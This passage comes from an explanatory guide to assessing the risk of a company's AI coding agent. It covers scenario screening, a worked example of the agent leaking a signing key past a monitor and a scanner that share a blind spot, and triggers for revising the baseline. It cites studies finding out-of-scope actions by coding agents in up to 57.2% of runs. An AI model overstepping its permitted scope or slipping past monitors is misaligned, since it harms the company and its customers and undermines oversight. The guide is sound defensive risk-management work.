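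Before deployment, the company has no usage log from which to build an operational profile. It could start with Anthropic's published analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, but its own engineers may have a different mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves estimating profiles from real use to future research. Zhao describes how much the assumed mix affected the results in that work. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so changing the proportions substantially changed its estimated reliability.

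The company can therefore use a range for the share of data tasks. If they make up 0.5% to 3% of all tasks, a limit of one out-of-scope action per 500 data tasks allows 20 to 120 such actions a year.

No affordable amount of testing would bring that range down to one a year, so the company has to limit what an out-of-scope action can do. Having several AI systems check each other may help less than expected. In Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote of the three models protected against the worst model's errors but was not clearly more reliable than the best model alone. The program that counts the votes can also fail.

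### Step 5: Screen the scenarios

By now the company may have several hundred scenarios. It sets a cutoff of 10⁻⁴ per year, or once in 10,000 years, and applies it under four rules:

1. Group scenarios that share a cause or lead to the same harm, and add up their frequencies first.
2. Compare the cutoff with the mean frequency for the whole year's tasks, or with an upper bound if nobody can justify a mean.
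3. Keep any scenario that could kill someone or cost more than $100 million, however unlikely it seems, if somebody can describe how the agent would contribute to it.
4. Report the total risk of the dropped scenarios, along with the worst of them.

The condition at the end of the third rule excludes the meteorite and any disaster for which nobody can suggest a mechanism. The company can also drop a severe scenario that is physically impossible, such as the agent deleting the disconnected backup.

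A fixed cutoff would drop a scenario in which the agent copies the company's signing key, a secret code that lets customers' computers check that an update is genuine, into a file that the company is about to publish. Criminals could then use the key to disguise malicious software as an official update, at an estimated cost of $1 billion.

| Step in the scenario | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The agent copies the key into the file | 0.2 times a year |
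| The monitor misses it | 1 in 1,000 |
| A separate scanner for secret codes also misses it | 1 in 1,000 |
| The key becomes public | 2 × 10⁻⁷ times a year |

This is 500 times below the cutoff, and the expected loss is only $200 a year. But the calculation assumes that the monitor and the scanner fail independently. Suppose both use the same list of code formats, and there is a 1% chance that the list lacks the format of this key. If it does, both will miss the key every time. The mean frequency is then:

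0.99 × 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002 per year

This is 20 times the cutoff, and the expected loss is about $2 million a year. The 1% is a guess, but the conclusion does not depend on its exact value. The mean would fall below the cutoff only if the company were more than 99.95% sure that the list is complete. Even then, the third rule would keep the scenario because of its cost.

Keeping a scenario requires somebody to describe how it could happen, name the safeguard that should stop it and test that safeguard. This need not take months of analysis. In this case, an engineer could try to publish a dummy key in the same format as the real one. The company could also move the real key to a separate device that the agent's computers cannot reach, probably for much less than $2 million.

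For the fourth rule, suppose the company drops 240 groups of scenarios. Cautious estimates of their losses add up to $90,000 a year, compared with $3 million for the groups it keeps, and the worst would cost $40 million.

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) handles rare harms differently. It tells public sector teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, "however unlikely they may seem", and sets no minimum likelihood for keeping one. Teams then score each scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores.

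The lowest likelihood score covers everything below 5%, so a risk of 4% and a risk of one in a million both score 1. The highest impact score starts at a loss of £1 million. The signing key scenario would score 1 × 5 = 5. A two-hour interruption with a 60% probability would score 4 × 2 = 8 and rank above it. The signing key scenario stays on the list, but a team that works from the top down may never reach it. The likelihood table also gives no time period, which matters for an agent with 2 million tasks a year.

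The toolkit is meant as a starting point, and its simple scores are easier to use than means and upper bounds. A team could keep the simple scores and add a separate list of severe scenarios that it must review whatever their score.

### Step 6: Decide when to rewrite the baseline

The company should choose the triggers for a revision before deployment, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad month.

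| Trigger | Work to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or new agent software | All tests, and every estimate that came from them |
| A new tool or permission | The search for scenarios, starting with what the agent can now reach |
| A new user group, such as contractors | The operational profile and the tests with vague requests |
| A safeguard outage longer than the baseline allows | Every scenario that relies on the safeguard |
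| An off-normal event more frequent than assumed | The estimates that use its frequency, after a search for the cause |

There is good evidence for the first trigger. *SNARE* (2026), a test that searches for scenarios in which coding agents overstep, found out-of-scope actions in 4.8% of runs for one combination of agent software and model and in 57.2% for another. These are not everyday rates either, but the gap is too wide for a company to assume that a new combination will behave like the old one. Changing only the software can matter as well, since Qu and colleagues found rates from 1.1% to 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different agent software. The lowest rates in their tests came from agents built with OpenHands, while the highest rate in *SNARE* came from OpenHands with another model. A company therefore cannot safely assume that a ranking from one test will hold in another.

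The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the company expects two out-of-scope actions a month and reviews the baseline after any month with six or more. If the true average is two and the events are independent, the chance of six or more in a month is about 1.7%, so the rule would give a false alarm about once in five years. A threshold of four would catch a real increase sooner but give nearly two false alarms a year.

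The number of alerts can also change because the monitor has changed. Zhao recommends keeping separate versions of the system and of the procedure that judges it, since a new judge can alter the measured failure rate even if the system stays the same. The company could run the old and new monitors on the same 10,000 past tasks and compare the results. It should also plant forbidden commands from time to time, because a fall in alerts may mean that the monitor is missing more forbidden commands.

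Musa and Ackerman describe the final task of reliability measurement as verifying that reliability in the field matches the test results. The company can do this by keeping an approved baseline of how the agent should run and a separate record of how it does run. A difference between the two never changes the baseline automatically. The company either restores the old practice, or it shows that the new one is safe and a named manager approves a revision. This prevents drift, such as four-minute reviews becoming normal.

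The company should always compare the agent's current tasks with the approved baseline, not with last month's tasks. Suppose the share of tasks that delete or move data starts at the approved 1% and grows by 10% each month, and the company's alert triggers at a rise of more than 25%. A month-to-month comparison will never trigger the alert, even though the share will have tripled after a year. If the company compares each month with the approved 1%, the alert will trigger in the third month. Valiaveedu similarly says that when a system keeps learning after release, engineers should compare its adjustments with its initial operation.

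The number of tasks can also become a poor measure of exposure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code was working on its own for longer. If the coding agent's average task grows from 10 minutes to 30, it may run three times as many commands while the number of tasks stays at 2 million. Musa and Ackerman avoid this problem by measuring exposure as a program's running time, and the company could record both running time and the number of tasks.

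The UK toolkit also suggests reassessing risks when the underlying model changes, and setting alerts for when performance in use differs from pre-deployment test results. It lets each team decide how large a difference should trigger an alert.

### Where the procedure depends on judgement

People have to decide what counts as out of scope, and they sometimes disagree. When Qu and colleagues had a sample of 50 runs labelled again, the agreement score was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is good, but if the company's own reviewers differed as much, some test runs labelled "clean" would not look clean to every reviewer.

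The operational profile, the grouping of scenarios and the 1% chance of a shared flaw also rest on judgement. The company could have two teams draft these parts separately, then compare the results. If one team puts the chance of a shared flaw at 1% and the other at 0.01%, they disagree about whether the signing key scenario falls above the cutoff. Spending an afternoon testing the list of formats would then be more useful than debating the number. Agreement would be weaker evidence if both teams had learned from the same managers and documents.

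The $100 million line is harder to set because it is a decision about values. The UK toolkit recommends that a department's board approve how much risk it will take. A company's board could do the same, but much of the $1 billion loss from a stolen signing key would fall on customers, who have no vote. If the company counted only its own costs, the same scenario might come to $80 million and fall below the line. The company should count losses to outsiders in full and let some outsiders see the list of scenarios, as the forester at Los Alamos did.

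Because the procedure is a synthesis, it has no track record. The company could start one by writing down, before each year begins, how many off-normal events of each class it expects. If it expects 24 out-of-scope actions and counts 90, it should give its next estimates much wider ranges.
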